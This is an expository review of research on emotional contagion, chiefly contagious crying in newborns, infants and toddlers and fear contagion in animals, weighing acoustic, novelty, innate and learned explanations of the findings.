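# Emotional contagion in infants and animals, and what becomes of it with development

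## What emotional contagion is, and what could become of it

When one baby in a nursery starts to cry, another often starts too. Psychologists call this contagious crying, and many regard it as the earliest human case of emotional contagion, which is coming to feel an emotion like someone else's because one perceives the signs of it. Adults catch moods from one another, and researchers have reported similar effects in rodents, pigs, dogs and birds, mostly with fear, pain or distress. If a newborn can feel distress merely because another newborn does, then concern for others might have roots that appear very early in life and evolved very long ago. But it might instead have quite different roots, since a baby who cries along with another does nothing to help.

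Taipale (2016), in *Self-regulation and Beyond*, uses the nursery scene to show how little the second baby has to understand. The baby feels a sadness of her own without having worked out that the other child is sad. On Taipale's reading, she also hasn't mistaken the other child's cry for her own, which would not explain why she begins to cry. Calm spreads in the same way, and babies tend to settle when the people around them are settled.

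### Three conditions

De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, set four conditions for empathy in a narrow sense: a person is in an emotional state, the state resembles another person's, observing or imagining the other's state caused it, and the person knows that the other is its source. The crying baby may fail the last condition. Emotional contagion requires only the first three, with the third limited to perceiving: the observer has an emotion that resembles another's and was caused by perceiving it. The observer may still know the source, as when someone realises halfway through dinner that they caught their gloom from a friend.

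The word "empathy" doesn't mark these distinctions well. Adriaense, Koski and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the comparative study of empathy and related phenomena in animals*, cite a review that found 43 definitions in research on humans alone and then added a 44th. The word works best as a general term for sharing, understanding or caring about another's feelings.

The second condition is also imprecise, because nobody has settled how similar the two states must be. De Vignemont and Singer ask whether both states need only be unpleasant or must also match in strength and bodily components. Only the looser standard is practical for newborns, because no available method could show that one baby's distress is hunger and another's is fright.

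Copying someone's expression or posture, which researchers call motor mimicry, is easily mistaken for emotional contagion. A baby may crease its face when someone else does, yet feel nothing in particular. In the influential 1994 definition by Elaine Hatfield and colleagues, people mimic others' faces, voices and movements and converge emotionally as a result. Prochazkova and Kret (2017), in *Connecting minds and sharing emotions through mimicry*, likewise argue that automatic mimicry gives rise to contagion. Contagion could be real even if this account of its mechanism is false. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019), in *Making sense of emotional contagion*, hold that it can occur with no motor mimicry at all. Mimicry may also occur without contagion. As Adriaense and colleagues point out, most human experiments until recently failed to show that people who mimic an expression then feel the emotion.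 Yawning is another reason not to equate copying with contagion, since there is no agreement on what emotion a yawn would carry, and children begin to catch yawns only at four or five, long after they first cry at other babies' cries.

### Four cases

Suppose a clap of thunder startles two babies in neighbouring cots. Both feel fear, but each would have cried even if alone, so the third condition fails and this is a shared reaction to one event. A second later, though, each baby also hears the other wail, and contagion may prolong the fright. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hide the thunder from one baby. Adriaense and colleagues recommend the same precaution for animal studies, in which the observer should perceive the frightened animal but not whatever frightened it. Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, argues that individuals learn to catch each other's emotions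 partly from moments when they react alike to the same event.

A baby upset by an ambulance siren has an emotion, but the siren has no feelings for hers to resemble. Taipale's caregiver, who covers the baby's ears as the ambulance passes, is protecting her from a noise. A cry is also a loud, unpleasant noise, and Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017), in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?*, argue that newborns may respond to acoustic features of a cry that have nothing to do with emotion. If so, the second baby in the nursery is in the same position as the baby who hears the siren, and her distress resembles her neighbour's only by accident.

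The line between catching distress from a cry and being upset by its sound is fine. Contagion requires no understanding, so a baby who catches distress from a cry is also responding to a sound. But if any equally harsh noise upsets her as much, the emotion behind the cry played no part. Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019), in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, criticize earlier research on toddlers' concern for leaving out this comparison.

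In the third case, a calm-looking nurse walks in, picks up the crying baby and settles her. The nurse appears to have no emotion like the baby's, so there seems to be no contagion, yet the baby gets help. The nurse may feel sympathy, a concern for the baby's welfare that need not match what the baby feels. De Vignemont and Singer give the example of feeling sorry for a jealous friend without feeling jealous. The nurse may instead be using perspective-taking, working out what the baby feels or needs, which a person can do without feeling anything. Or the nurse may just be doing a job. The nurse may also have caught the baby's distress and damped it. De Vignemont and Singer mention medical practitioners among the people who acquire that sort of control with practice.

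Finally, an adult visitor hears the crying, feels awful and leaves the room to stop feeling awful. This is personal distress, an aversive, self-focused response that motivates one to relieve one's own discomfort. Adriaense and colleagues, following the psychologist Daniel Batson, distinguish between feeling distress *as* the other does, *for* the other, and merely *at* seeing the other suffer. The visitor's distress is of the last kind, whatever caused it. Contagion is one possible cause. Boch and Lamm (2017), in *The multiple facets of empathy*, explain that an individual who lacks the self–other distinction doesn't register the feeling as somebody else's, and so can't attribute it correctly or regulate it, and contagion can turn into personal distress. But the visitor might also feel disgust or panic while the baby feels pain, in which case the personal distress doesn't match the baby's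 feeling.

If the door is locked, the visitor may rock the baby only to get some quiet, which to an observer would look much like what the nurse did. Boch and Lamm raise the same problem about dogs that approach an unhappy person. Comforting behaviour can come from concern or from a wish to lower one's own stress, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

### What a cry, a face or a pulse can show

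Newborns and animals cannot report what they feel, so researchers infer it from behaviour and physiology. None of the usual signs is enough by itself to show that all three conditions are met.

Crying is good evidence that a baby is upset, but it doesn't reveal much about why, since thunder, sirens, hunger and another baby's distress can all cause it. The absence of crying is also hard to interpret. In *Contagious Crying Revisited*, Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025) played one-minute recordings to 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the United Kingdom. Only about half of the trials with crying or laughter produced any visible emotional response. In the other trials, the infants may have felt nothing, or felt something and contained it. Facial expressions are ambiguous too, because a matching expression may be mimicry, and older humans can put one on at will.

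Heart rate avoids the problem of posed or copied expressions, but it measures arousal, the intensity of a state, and not valence, whether the state is pleasant or unpleasant. A racing heart fits fear, excitement and plain attention. It is also an unreliable sign of arousal at another's trouble. In the experiments that Adriaense and colleagues review, greylag geese's hearts sped up when they watched other greylag geese fight, while pigs that watched other pigs under restraint froze and paid close attention with no change in heart rate. Stress hormones have the same limitation as heart rate, because levels may rise in two animals for different reasons.

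A thermal camera can measure skin temperature at the tip of the nose, which depends on blood flow and so, again, on arousal. Vreden and colleagues found that infants' nose temperature changed by about as much when they heard laughter as when they heard crying, and that it rose in some trials and fell in others for both sounds. The size of an infant's temperature change also didn't predict how that infant behaved. The method did distinguish crying from a siren-like sound with a similar pattern of loudness, but it could not show that the infants felt bad when they heard the crying. It is also hard to tell what causes a temperature change. In one experiment that Adriaense and colleagues describe, chimpanzees' noses cooled when they saw a person with a fake wound who showed no pain, so there was no expression of emotion for them to catch.

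Researchers can learn more by combining signs and choosing comparisons that isolate the cause, as a study of mother hens did. When their chicks were in distress and the hens could not see its source, the hens' eye temperature fell, their heart rate rose, they preened less and they called to the chicks. This combination did not appear in three comparison conditions. Even so, the researchers concluded that they could not fully separate an unpleasant emotion from heightened attention. Adriaense and colleagues therefore want to add a test of valence, such as whether an animal that has watched another in a bad state then treats an ambiguous signal as a sign of something bad. That would help test the second condition. No instrument can establish the third, which depends on the design of the experiment.

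### Four possible outcomes

By adulthood, most people can hear a baby cry without crying themselves, and many will go and help. Researchers disagree about what changes between infancy and adulthood, and there are four main possibilities.

Later concern may grow out of contagion. In the layered account, contagion is the core of empathy, and sympathy and perspective-taking form around it. The idea is common. *Emotional Contagion in Animals* (Gallup, 2024), for example, introduces contagion as a "substructure" for more advanced forms of empathy. The account predicts that contagion comes first, but that order is weak evidence because one ability can precede another without producing it, as crawling precedes talking. A riskier prediction is that concern depends on contagion. If it does, children who catch little emotion early on should develop less concern, or develop it later, and mature concern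 should still contain some sharing of the other's feeling.

The second possibility is that contagion persists and people learn to regulate it by changing its strength, duration or expression. At first the caregiver does much of the regulating, by soothing the baby or removing the noise. For adults, De Vignemont and Singer describe a late-appraisal model, in which signs of emotion automatically trigger a matching response, and information about the situation then strengthens or inhibits it. They contrast this with an early-appraisal model, in which the brain evaluates the situation first and the response may never start. If late appraisal is right, an adult who ends up calm should first show a brief trace of the response, and the full feeling should return when tiredness or overload weakens control.

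An experiment by Singer and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether people inhibit a response to others' pain or never have it. Men played a money game with other people, then watched them receive painful stimulation. Brain areas that respond to one's own pain became active when a fair player was in pain, but not when an unfair player was. Brain scans of that kind are too slow to show whether the men inhibited the response or it never arose. Heyes cites later recordings of the brain's electrical activity that showed a response to others' pain at about 140 milliseconds, whether people were attending to the pain or distracted from it. This suggests that the response starts automatically, at least for pain.

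Third, children may unlearn contagion. According to Heyes's Learned Matching hypothesis, a baby who hears her own crying while distressed comes to associate the sound with the feeling, and another baby's cry then revives the feeling. Heyes calls the result "both agile and fragile", because new experience can redirect it and social change can break it. An older child hears plenty of crying while warm, fed and content, and if the association depends on the pairing, those occasions should weaken it. The response would then be gone rather than suppressed, so tiredness should not bring it back, but new experience of distress together with its sounds should. Of the four outcomes, only this one presupposes that contagion was learned; an innate response could support later concern or come under control just as well as a learned one.

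The last possibility is that concern develops independently of contagion. Instead of a single line of development, Yamamoto (2017), in *Primate empathy*, proposes three factors that can occur separately or in combination: matching others, understanding them, and prosociality, the tendency to act for their benefit. This predicts that some individuals catch little emotion but care a lot, that others do the reverse, and that training can change one without changing the other. Yamamoto's own evidence is that chimpanzees who can take another's perspective do not necessarily offer help. This suggests that understanding can occur without helping, but leaves open whether helping can occur without shared feeling. Vreden and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that infants near the end of their first year already respond to others' distress with both concern and distress of their own. Two independent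 systems would produce this pattern, but so would a layered system that starts early.

Some of these outcomes can occur together. Concern might grow out of contagion only in children who can regulate the contagion. Consistent with this, Vreden and colleagues cite a finding that infants who reacted strongly to negative events were later more empathic if they could regulate their emotions well enough. Independent concern is compatible with either regulation or unlearning, since on that view concern doesn't depend on what happens to contagion. A person can't both regulate a response and have unlearned it at the same time, though they might have unlearned the response to strangers' babies and still restrain it with their own. Early appraisal can look like unlearning because no response occurs in either case. If a change in the situation brings the response back without new learning, early appraisal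 had been preventing it.

The layered account is hard to reconcile with unlearning. An adult who has truly lost contagion should care less about other people's suffering if concern still depends on contagion, but could care as much as anyone if contagion was needed only to get concern started.

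## Contagious crying from birth to the second year

Charlotte Bühler and Hildegard Hetzer reported in 1928 that young babies tend to cry when they hear crying. Later researchers have mostly accepted this but disagree about why it happens. The baby may be catching another baby's distress, may dislike the noise, or may be reacting to a sound she has not heard before.

### Newborns and recorded cries

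In the basic experiment, a researcher plays newborns a recording of another newborn's cry and a different sound for comparison. The researcher then measures how soon and how much they cry in response to each.

In 1971, Simner tested how three-day-old babies responded to different sounds. According to Vreden and colleagues, the babies cried most at the cry of a baby of about their own age, and less at white noise (a steady hiss), an artificial cry or the cry of an older infant. Sagi and Hoffman in 1976, and Martin and Clark in 1982, found the same general pattern. Heyes's review of the three studies reports that babies in their first three days cried more at another newborn's cry than at white noise of equal volume, background noise, computer-synthesised crying or the cries of an infant chimpanzee.

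Newborns cry a good deal whatever they hear, so their crying during background noise serves as a baseline. White noise shows that loudness alone isn't enough to increase it. The synthesised cry tests whether a rough imitation is enough, though how much it rules out depends on how good the imitation was. The chimpanzee's cries are the most informative comparison because they come from a live animal that is presumably upset. If newborns cry less at them, then newborns either don't respond to distress in general or can't recognise it in another species.

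Ruffman and colleagues describe Martin and Clark's finding that babies who were calm at the outset cried substantially more at another newborn's cry than at an older infant's. Babies who are already crying when the recording starts may simply carry on, but that can't explain this result. Vreden and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often used only one recorded cry, which is a harder problem to dismiss. If that recording happened to be unusually shrill, the babies may have been reacting to the shrillness, and testing more babies would not correct for it.

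### A baby's own cry

A recording of a newborn's own crying seems like an ideal control, because it is as harsh as another newborn's cry but doesn't come from another baby in distress. If newborns cry because the sound is unpleasant, they should react about as strongly to their own cry as to a stranger's.

Results conflict on whether newborns cry more at their own recorded cry or at another baby's. According to Heyes, Simner found some evidence that they cried more at their own, while Martin and Clark found that they cried less. Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999), in *Can newborns discriminate between their own cry and the cry of another newborn infant?*, played 20 awake newborns either their own cry or another infant's, and measured their facial expressions and how fast they sucked on something that gave no milk. The babies who heard another infant showed a distressed face more often and for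 longer, and their sucking slowed in the first minute. Another 20 newborns, who heard the recordings while asleep, reacted similarly but later and more weakly.

Facial expressions are better evidence of distress than a drop in sucking, since a baby may also stop sucking to listen. Researchers also disagree about whether contagion makes babies suck less or more. Bulgarelli and Jones (2023), in *The typical and atypical development of empathy*, give increased sucking as one sign of contagion.

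In two of the three studies, therefore, babies responded more to another baby's cry than to their own. Heyes points out that in Martin and Clark's study the babies had produced their "own" cries only 30 seconds before the test, so they had just heard those cries, whereas the other baby's cry was new to them. Heyes concludes that novelty probably produced the difference, and gives more weight to Simner's result, which fits the Learned Matching hypothesis.

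At most, novelty explains why one newborn's cry upsets a baby more than another newborn's cry. White noise, a computer-generated cry and a chimpanzee's cry are also new to a newborn, and probably stranger than another baby's cry. If novelty were enough to make newborns cry, these sounds should have had at least as much effect, but they had less.

Dondi and colleagues concluded only that newborns can tell their own cry from another newborn's. This does not necessarily mean that newborns distinguish themselves from others, because a baby could tell the cries apart by sound alone, without registering that one of them expresses somebody else's feeling. A newborn also may not find her recorded cry very familiar, since people hear their own voices partly through the bones of the skull, which is why recordings of oneself sound odd.

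A better test would play every recording to both the baby who made it and another baby, so that differences in harshness cancelled out. It would also leave a long gap between recording and test, or let the babies hear both cries equally often beforehand. Lucarini, de la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues (2026), in *Do babies perceive cries as speech?*, still list newborns' responses to their own cries as a topic for future studies.

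Their paper also shows how much the field depends on old experiments. When Lucarini and colleagues state that newborns cry on hearing other newborns, they cite studies from 1976, 1982 and 1999. Their own experiment instead compared how newborns' brains respond to cries and to speech. For about 16 minutes, babies one to four days old heard short cries and French sentences in separate blocks of about 20 seconds, while a cap of light sensors measured blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers tested 70 babies and excluded 22 for fussiness or crying, an unusually high rate that they attribute to contagion.

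That could be right, but it isn't a replication, because every baby heard both cries and speech. Without a speech-only group, there is no way to tell how many would have cried anyway while wearing a cap. The data from the babies who stayed in the study don't support the idea either. If the cries had unsettled them, one would expect more of the recording to be spoiled during cries than during speech, but the researchers could use 61 per cent of the data from the cries and 58 per cent from the speech. However, this comparison leaves out the babies who didn't cope with the study.

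In the brain measurements, newborns responded more strongly to cries than to speech in one region on the right side of the brain, although the sounds had the same length and intensity. Italian adults who knew no French showed the reverse. Lucarini and colleagues think newborns respond strongly to cries because crying is the one vocal signal they can make themselves. They argue that novelty does not explain the response, because it should have affected only the areas that process sound, whereas cries also activated an area towards the front of the brain, near regions that control movement. They accept that arousal may have contributed. The measurements do not show whether the babies felt distressed, and many of them were asleep or nearly so.

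### Whether the noise is enough

Sounds that express no emotion can upset people, as Ruffman and colleagues' 2017 acoustic objection requires. In a later paper, they cite an experiment in which adults rated the unpleasantness of 75 sounds from 0 to 9. A knife scraping on a bottle scored 8.10, while a baby's cry came 25th with 5.92. In another experiment, the sound of fingernails on a blackboard made listeners sweat.

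Ruffman and colleagues rely most on the finding that newborns react much less to an older infant's cry than to another newborn's. If newborns caught distress from cries, this difference would be odd, because an older infant who cries is just as upset as a newborn, and adults respond with empathy to both. But a newborn's cry is lower in pitch, and Ruffman and colleagues suggest that newborns may find some quality of newborn cries especially unpleasant, whatever the cries express.

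The adult ratings give little support to the acoustic explanation. Adults generally found higher-frequency sounds more unpleasant, so a newborn's lower-pitched cry should be milder than an older infant's, yet it upsets newborns more. Pitch is only one feature of a cry, and newborns may dislike different sounds from adults. But the acoustic explanation then depends on newborns having a special dislike of a sound that newborns make, and it no longer looks much simpler than the explanation it is meant to replace.

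Newborns' response to the older infant's cry is evidence that they lack a general sensitivity to distress, but they might still have a narrow one that responds to cries like their own and to little else. This could still count as emotional contagion, because the definition does not require the listener to respond to every sign of emotion or to copy anyone's face. *Infant Emotional Mimicry of Strangers* (Salvadori, Colonnesi and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier research that infants begin to mimic crying and laughing faces at about five months, and the newborns in these experiments only heard the cries.

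### From one month to nine

In Hoffman's theory of how empathy develops, contagious crying is part of a first stage that lasts roughly a year, before concern for the other person appears. Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, argue that the theory underestimates infants. If Hoffman is right about contagion, babies should keep crying at other babies' cries for months, but studies of this period have produced conflicting results.

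Hay, Nash and Pedersen (1981), in *Responses of Six-Month-Olds to the Distress of Their Peers*, observed babies together instead of playing them recordings. They put 12 pairs of six-month-olds in a laboratory playroom with both mothers present. The babies usually watched when their partner became upset, but they rarely became upset themselves. The frequency, duration and timing of one baby's fussing were statistically unrelated to the other's. The presence or absence of toys predicted a baby's distress better than the other baby's distress did.

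The one exception was in the sessions without toys, where the pattern of fussing gave some indication that one baby's distress gradually increased the other's. This might be contagion that appears only when a baby has nothing else to attend to. Or boredom might have made both babies steadily more upset, without either affecting the other. Twelve pairs are too few to decide between these explanations, or to rule out a modest amount of contagion in the sessions with toys.

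By contrast, in *Contagious crying beyond the first days of life*, Geangu, Benga and colleagues (2010) played a recording of an infant crying in pain to babies of one, three, six and nine months. At all four ages, the babies showed more vocal distress and more anger and sadness in their faces while it played. The reaction did not decline with age, and boys and girls reacted about equally.

Six-month-olds were largely unmoved in one laboratory and upset in another, but the sounds they heard were very different. A partner's fussing in a playroom stops and starts, and a mother is there to deal with it, while a pain cry from a loudspeaker goes on until the researcher turns it off. Hay and colleagues thought that surroundings and caregivers would limit any build-up of distress. Together, the two results suggest that babies at this age can still become upset at another's crying, but that everyday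 crying often doesn't upset them.

Geangu and colleagues' result does little to settle the acoustic objection, because a pain cry is harsh as well as sad, and babies may be reacting to the harshness. The result counts more against the explanation that babies react to cries because they are novel. By nine months a baby has heard a great deal of crying, if only her own, so a reaction to novelty should have faded.

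Bulgarelli and Jones write that contagious crying becomes much less common by five months, citing Martin and Clark. But Martin and Clark tested newborns, so their study can't show what happens at five months. Geangu and colleagues found no such decline.

### Toddlers, adults and white noise

When studying children in their second year, researchers mostly look for milder reactions in the face rather than crying. In one experiment that Ruffman and colleagues describe, children of 18 and 24 months showed more concern and more distress when they listened to a crying infant than to a neutral one. But crying is also louder and less pleasant to hear, so the comparison doesn't show whether the children were reacting to the emotion or the noise.

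Ruffman and colleagues therefore added a harsh, emotionless sound. They showed one-minute videos to 52 children between two and three years old and to 61 adults. The infant in the video cried, laughed or babbled, or else had a neutral face while white noise played. The researchers altered the white noise so that its pitch rose and fell much as in the other recordings and its average intensity was similar. The children sat on the laps of caregivers, who wore blindfolds and listened to classical music through headphones so that they couldn't cue the children. Coders who didn't know which video was playing rated each viewer's happiness and sadness every three seconds, on scales from 1 (no expression) to 5 (intense), and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other.

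The toddlers reacted almost identically to crying and to white noise (Cohen's *d* = 0.10, *p* = 0.47), while adults looked clearly less happy in response to crying (*d* = 0.41, *p* = 0.003). Toddlers looked happier in response to laughter than to any other video, by about half a standard deviation, so the videos did affect them. Ruffman and colleagues conclude that toddlers' reaction to crying is better described as a response to an unpleasant sound than as empathy.

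The sadness ratings on their own call for more caution. On the scale, where 1 meant no expression at all, toddlers averaged 1.05 for both crying and white noise. They reacted alike to the two sounds mainly because they hardly reacted to either, and ratings this close to the bottom of the scale don't show that the sounds affected them equally. Adults were not much more expressive, averaging 1.25 for crying and 1.13 for white noise, and more than 40 per cent of both groups showed no emotion in response to the crying video.

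Ruffman and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough, because an equally large group of adults showed a difference and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference in toddlers (a Bayes factor of 0.09, where anything under 0.33 counts as support for no effect). By a standard calculation, a sample of 52 children gives roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the adults', but only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting one half that size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that toddlers' facial responses to crying and noise differ less clearly than adults' do, but weaker evidence that toddlers don't distinguish the two sounds at all.

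The toddlers may have smiled at laughter because it is a pleasant noise. Ruffman and colleagues treat the smiles as contagion, since laughter made the toddlers happier than babbling did, but the experiment included no pleasant noise without emotion, such as a tune or a rattle. If researchers must rule out a reaction to the noise itself before counting toddlers' frowns at crying as contagion, they should do the same for smiles at laughter.

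### A siren that rises and falls like a cry

Vreden and colleagues tried to answer the acoustic objection with a much larger sample of 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months. Of these, 203 lived in the Ugandan city of Mbarara, 53 in the rural region of Budongo in western Uganda, and 57 in north-east England. In each trial, the infant sat on the mother's lap and watched ten seconds of silent cartoon, then a minute of rising bubbles while a recording played, then half a minute of cartoon with a lullaby. The mothers had their ears covered so that they would not pass on a reaction to the sounds. Every infant heard crying in one trial and laughing, babbling or an artificial siren in the other, with a break of at least two minutes between them. The researchers edited the siren so that its loudness varied in the same pattern as the crying. They prepared four recordings of each kind of sound so that one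 unusual cry could not determine the result.

Coders rated the infants' expressions and vocal sounds from 0 to 3. Infants showed more negative emotion in response to crying than to the siren, as emotional contagion predicts, whereas toddlers had not shown more in response to crying than to white noise. The difference was small (0.16 points, standard error 0.06, *p* = 0.034). The coders did not rate reactions to babbling, so the ratings can't show how many infants would have frowned at a baby who wasn't upset.

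The nose temperatures do include babbling. The largest change from an infant's starting temperature was 0.24 degrees greater for crying than for the siren (standard error 0.04, *p* < 0.001) and 0.12 degrees greater for crying than for babbling (*p* = 0.016). The change was also 0.12 degrees greater for babbling than for the siren, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085). Taken at face value, these estimates mean that half of the gap between crying and the siren appears even when the recorded baby is content. That half may be interest in other babies' voices, and only the other half could be a response to distress.

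The temperature response to laughter exceeded that to the siren by 0.23 degrees, compared with 0.24 for crying, and laughter and crying did not differ significantly from each other. Vreden and colleagues see a hint that infants catch negative emotions more readily than positive ones, because crying differed significantly from babbling and laughter did not. But the temperatures are better evidence that emotional voices in general arouse infants than that distressed voices have a particular effect.

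The infants' faces supply some of the missing information, since they looked more negative at crying than at the siren. Infants also matched crying more strongly than laughter, by 0.26 points, although this compares frowns at one sound with smiles at another. While the averages suggest that crying both aroused the infants and made them feel bad, there was no sign that the two happened in the same infant, as emotional contagion requires. An infant's temperature change did not predict its expression (*p* = 0.99). Some infants may have frowned without much arousal while others became aroused without frowning, which would produce the same averages.

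Vreden and colleagues offer two explanations for this lack of correlation. Skin temperature changes slowly and expressions change at once, so the two measures may not correlate even when they reflect the same feeling. Alternatively, some infants may calm themselves before their arousal shows on their faces. The lack of correlation is poor evidence for the second explanation, because unrelated measures would also be uncorrelated.

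The siren counters the acoustic objection only to the extent that it sounded like a cry. It had the same pattern of loudness, and the researchers gave all the recordings the same peak volume. But a cry also has a distinctive pitch and roughness, which may be what makes it unpleasant. The white noise played to toddlers roughly matched a cry's changes in pitch and still sounded like white noise. Researchers can keep improving the match, but a sound that shared every acoustic feature with a cry would be a cry. Ruffman and colleagues propose testing instead whether toddlers who are unhappier at crying also learn emotion words faster or recognise themselves earlier, and whether unhappiness at white noise lacks these links.

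Vreden and colleagues expected Ugandan infants to be less expressive than British ones, because earlier work had found that mothers in rural African communities tend to prefer babies who show little emotion. They found no difference in expression between the sites. British infants did have larger temperature changes than infants in Mbarara (by 0.46 degrees) and Budongo (by 0.56), but this was true for every sound, including the siren, so it doesn't look like a difference in contagion. Vreden and colleagues suggest that the Ugandan infants' changes were smaller because they live in fuller households and are more used to noise, which is plausible but untested. The more important finding is that Ugandan infants responded in much the same pattern as British ones, even though all the recorded babies were European or North American. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had studied contagious crying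 outside Western populations before.

### How long the crying lasts

Strangely, 10-month-olds distinguished crying from a harsh noise, but two-year-olds did not. This may be partly because Vreden and colleagues had six times as many children and could detect a smaller effect. They also suggest that a one-minute recording was too short to upset toddlers, who could control their feelings for that long. Short recordings had produced little distress in younger infants too.

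| Study | Age | Length of crying | Visible distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simner (1971) | 3 days | 4 to 6 minutes | Frequent, but only after 2 to 3 minutes |
| Dondi and colleagues (1999) | Newborn | 4 to 6 minutes | Frequent, but only after 2 to 3 minutes |
| Roth-Hanania and colleagues (2011) | 8 to 16 months | 1 minute | Very rare |
| Vreden and colleagues (2025) | 10 to 11 months | 1 minute | Some emotion in about half of crying and laughing trials |
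| Ruffman and colleagues (2019) | 2 to 3 years | 1 minute | Very slight; none in 42 per cent of toddlers |

The description of the two newborn studies comes from Vreden and colleagues, who describe them together. Newborns heard long recordings and everyone else heard short ones, so the table can't show whether length or age matters. The study by Geangu and colleagues helps separate the two. Its recording, which Vreden and colleagues count among the long and intense ones, upset nine-month-olds as much as younger babies. This suggests that length and intensity account for a good part of the apparent decline. Vreden and colleagues also found in trial runs that most infants could comfortably take only about a minute.

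Long recordings make contagion harder to identify, because a baby who starts to cry in the third minute may have been catching distress all along or may just have had enough of the noise. Vreden and colleagues suspect that such overload has led researchers to overestimate contagion. But noise alone can't explain the newborn results, since white noise of equal volume made newborns cry less. In the experiment by Dondi and colleagues, awake newborns' sucking had already slowed during the first minute of another baby's cry, so they were reacting to the sound in some way well before noise could have worn them down.

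Outside the laboratory, crying often lasts longer than a minute, and children are free to walk away from it. Bulgarelli and Jones report 21 hours of observation in a North London nursery, in one class of two- to three-year-olds and another of three- to four-year-olds. They say they saw signs of contagion "very rarely", but their table of typical behaviour gives crying along as about 40 per cent of the younger children's reactions to a crying classmate, and no reaction as the rest. The percentage deserves little trust, because they don't explain this discrepancy, give no count of episodes, and describe only one episode in detail for that class.

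In that episode, a boy who had wet himself lay on the floor crying loudly while a teacher tried to console him. The other children took no notice for a couple of minutes. Then a girl sat down beside him and began to cry. After about a minute she stopped of her own accord and went off to play in the sandpit. A second girl came over, stared at him and cried, then left and stopped crying. A third child only stared, and five or six others carried on with what they were doing throughout. In the older class, no one cried when a classmate did, though many children went over to look and a few had sad faces.

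The delay of a couple of minutes resembles the delay in the newborn experiments, although one episode can't establish a pattern. The girls may have caught the boy's distress, disliked the noise or wanted some of the teacher's attention. Both went up to him before they started to cry, and both stopped by themselves while he was still crying.

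## Whether contagion is innate or learned

A newborn who cries at another baby's cry has had at most a few days to learn to do so. Many researchers therefore treat contagious crying as innate, meaning that the link between another's distress and the baby's own develops without learning. But even a three-day-old has heard a lot of crying, most of it her own, and that may be enough experience for her to have learned the response.

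### The perception-action model

The best-known theory on the innate side is the perception-action model, which Preston and de Waal present in *Empathy* (2002). According to the model, an observer who attends to another individual's state automatically activates her own representations of that state, the situation and the individual. A representation here is a pattern of brain activity that reliably recurs in response to a given thing. The pattern that occurs in response to another's fear overlaps with the one involved in the observer's own fear, so it also triggers or prepares the bodily responses of fear, unless something inhibits them.

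Preston and de Waal think this design evolved for reasons that had little to do with kindness. It is efficient to use the same representations for recognising events and responding to them, and an animal that becomes frightened when its neighbours do can flee from a predator it hasn't seen. The design also helps parents notice when their young are in distress. A deaf chimpanzee in a zoo lost several infants, although she took great interest in them, because she didn't react to their soft distress calls when she sat on them or held them badly. Her case shows how much a mother's response to distress can matter, but it doesn't show whether hearing mothers have to learn that response.

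Heyes treats Preston and de Waal's model as the leading nativist theory, on which humans and some other animals inherit the tendency to match others' emotions. But Preston and de Waal also hold that experience helps to form representations and strengthens responses to others, and they reject a strict division between nature and nurture. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to the development of every trait. The dispute is about whether the link between a feeling and its outward signs must be learned, so that an individual who had never experienced the two together could not catch that feeling from someone else.

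### How Learned Matching works

Heyes hypothesizes that newborns learn to associate distress with the sound of crying when they cry and hear themselves. The association would work in both directions, so another baby's cry could then make them distressed.

For this kind of learning, the sound and the feeling must occur close together in time, and one must predict the other. Psychologists often express the second requirement as a difference between two probabilities:

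ΔP = P(distress | crying) − P(distress | no crying)

Suppose a newborn is upset in 90 per cent of the moments when she hears crying, because the crying is usually her own, and in 10 per cent of the moments when she doesn't. The difference is 80 percentage points, so she should learn a strong association. If she were upset equally often with and without the sound, the difference would be zero and she should learn no association.

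Although a baby can hear herself, she can't see her own frown, so she needs to see other people frown while she feels the way frowning people feel. Heyes describes two ways this happens. In synchronous emotion, people react alike to the same event, as football fans do when their team misses a penalty, and each sees her own emotion on other people's faces. In affect mirroring, a caregiver copies the baby's expression, so a sad baby sees a sad face.

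Babies seem to get plenty of mirroring. Heyes cites studies in which Western infants spent about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. During this contact, the two matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79 per cent of cases the caregiver was copying the baby. The caregiver therefore copied the baby nearly 50 times an hour, although not all of this copying involved emotion. Heyes also cites evidence that children of depressed mothers experience less mirroring and are less empathic. This fits the hypothesis that contagion is learned, but depressed mothers may differ in many other ways, including the genes they pass on.

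The learning process does not itself favour matching other people's feelings. A child who regularly felt pleasure while others were in pain would learn to enjoy their pain by the same process. Most children learn to match because they usually see or hear the signs of a feeling while having that feeling themselves. Robots trained by imitation have acquired matching responses in this way, which shows that the process can work but not that babies rely on it.

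### Predictions about cries, partners and cultures

If a newborn learns contagious crying from hearing herself cry, a recording of her own cry should upset her more than another baby's cry. Heyes argues that an inherited response to other people's emotions should not work like that. Studies conflict on which cry upsets newborns more. The prediction also separates the learned and inherited accounts less clearly than Heyes suggests, because the perception-action model implies stronger responses to individuals who resemble the observer, and a baby's own recorded cry resembles her crying more closely than another baby's does.

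Newborns' weaker response to older infants' cries raises the same problem. Heyes considers it an anomaly for nativists, but Preston and de Waal had already listed it as evidence that similarity matters, so both theories can explain it. A better test would change how a newborn hears her own crying, perhaps by playing it back to her at a lower pitch as she cries. Learned Matching predicts that she would come to respond more to other low-pitched cries. If the preference for the normal newborn cry is inborn, it should persist.

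Both theories also predict stronger contagion between familiar partners. Preston and de Waal argue that individuals who depend on each other pay each other more attention and have more similar representations. Heyes argues that cage-mates have been frightened together more often. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Observational fear learning involves affective pain system and Cav1.2 Ca2+ channels*, found that male mice froze more when they watched their mates receive shocks than when they watched unfamiliar females, but only if the pair had lived together for at least ten weeks. Pairs that had lived together for one week, or for four to five, showed no clear difference. A slow build-up would be expected from either learning or a growing bond. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing animals that have lived together peacefully with animals that have met only during shared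 frights. Heyes's hypothesis predicts stronger contagion in the second group.

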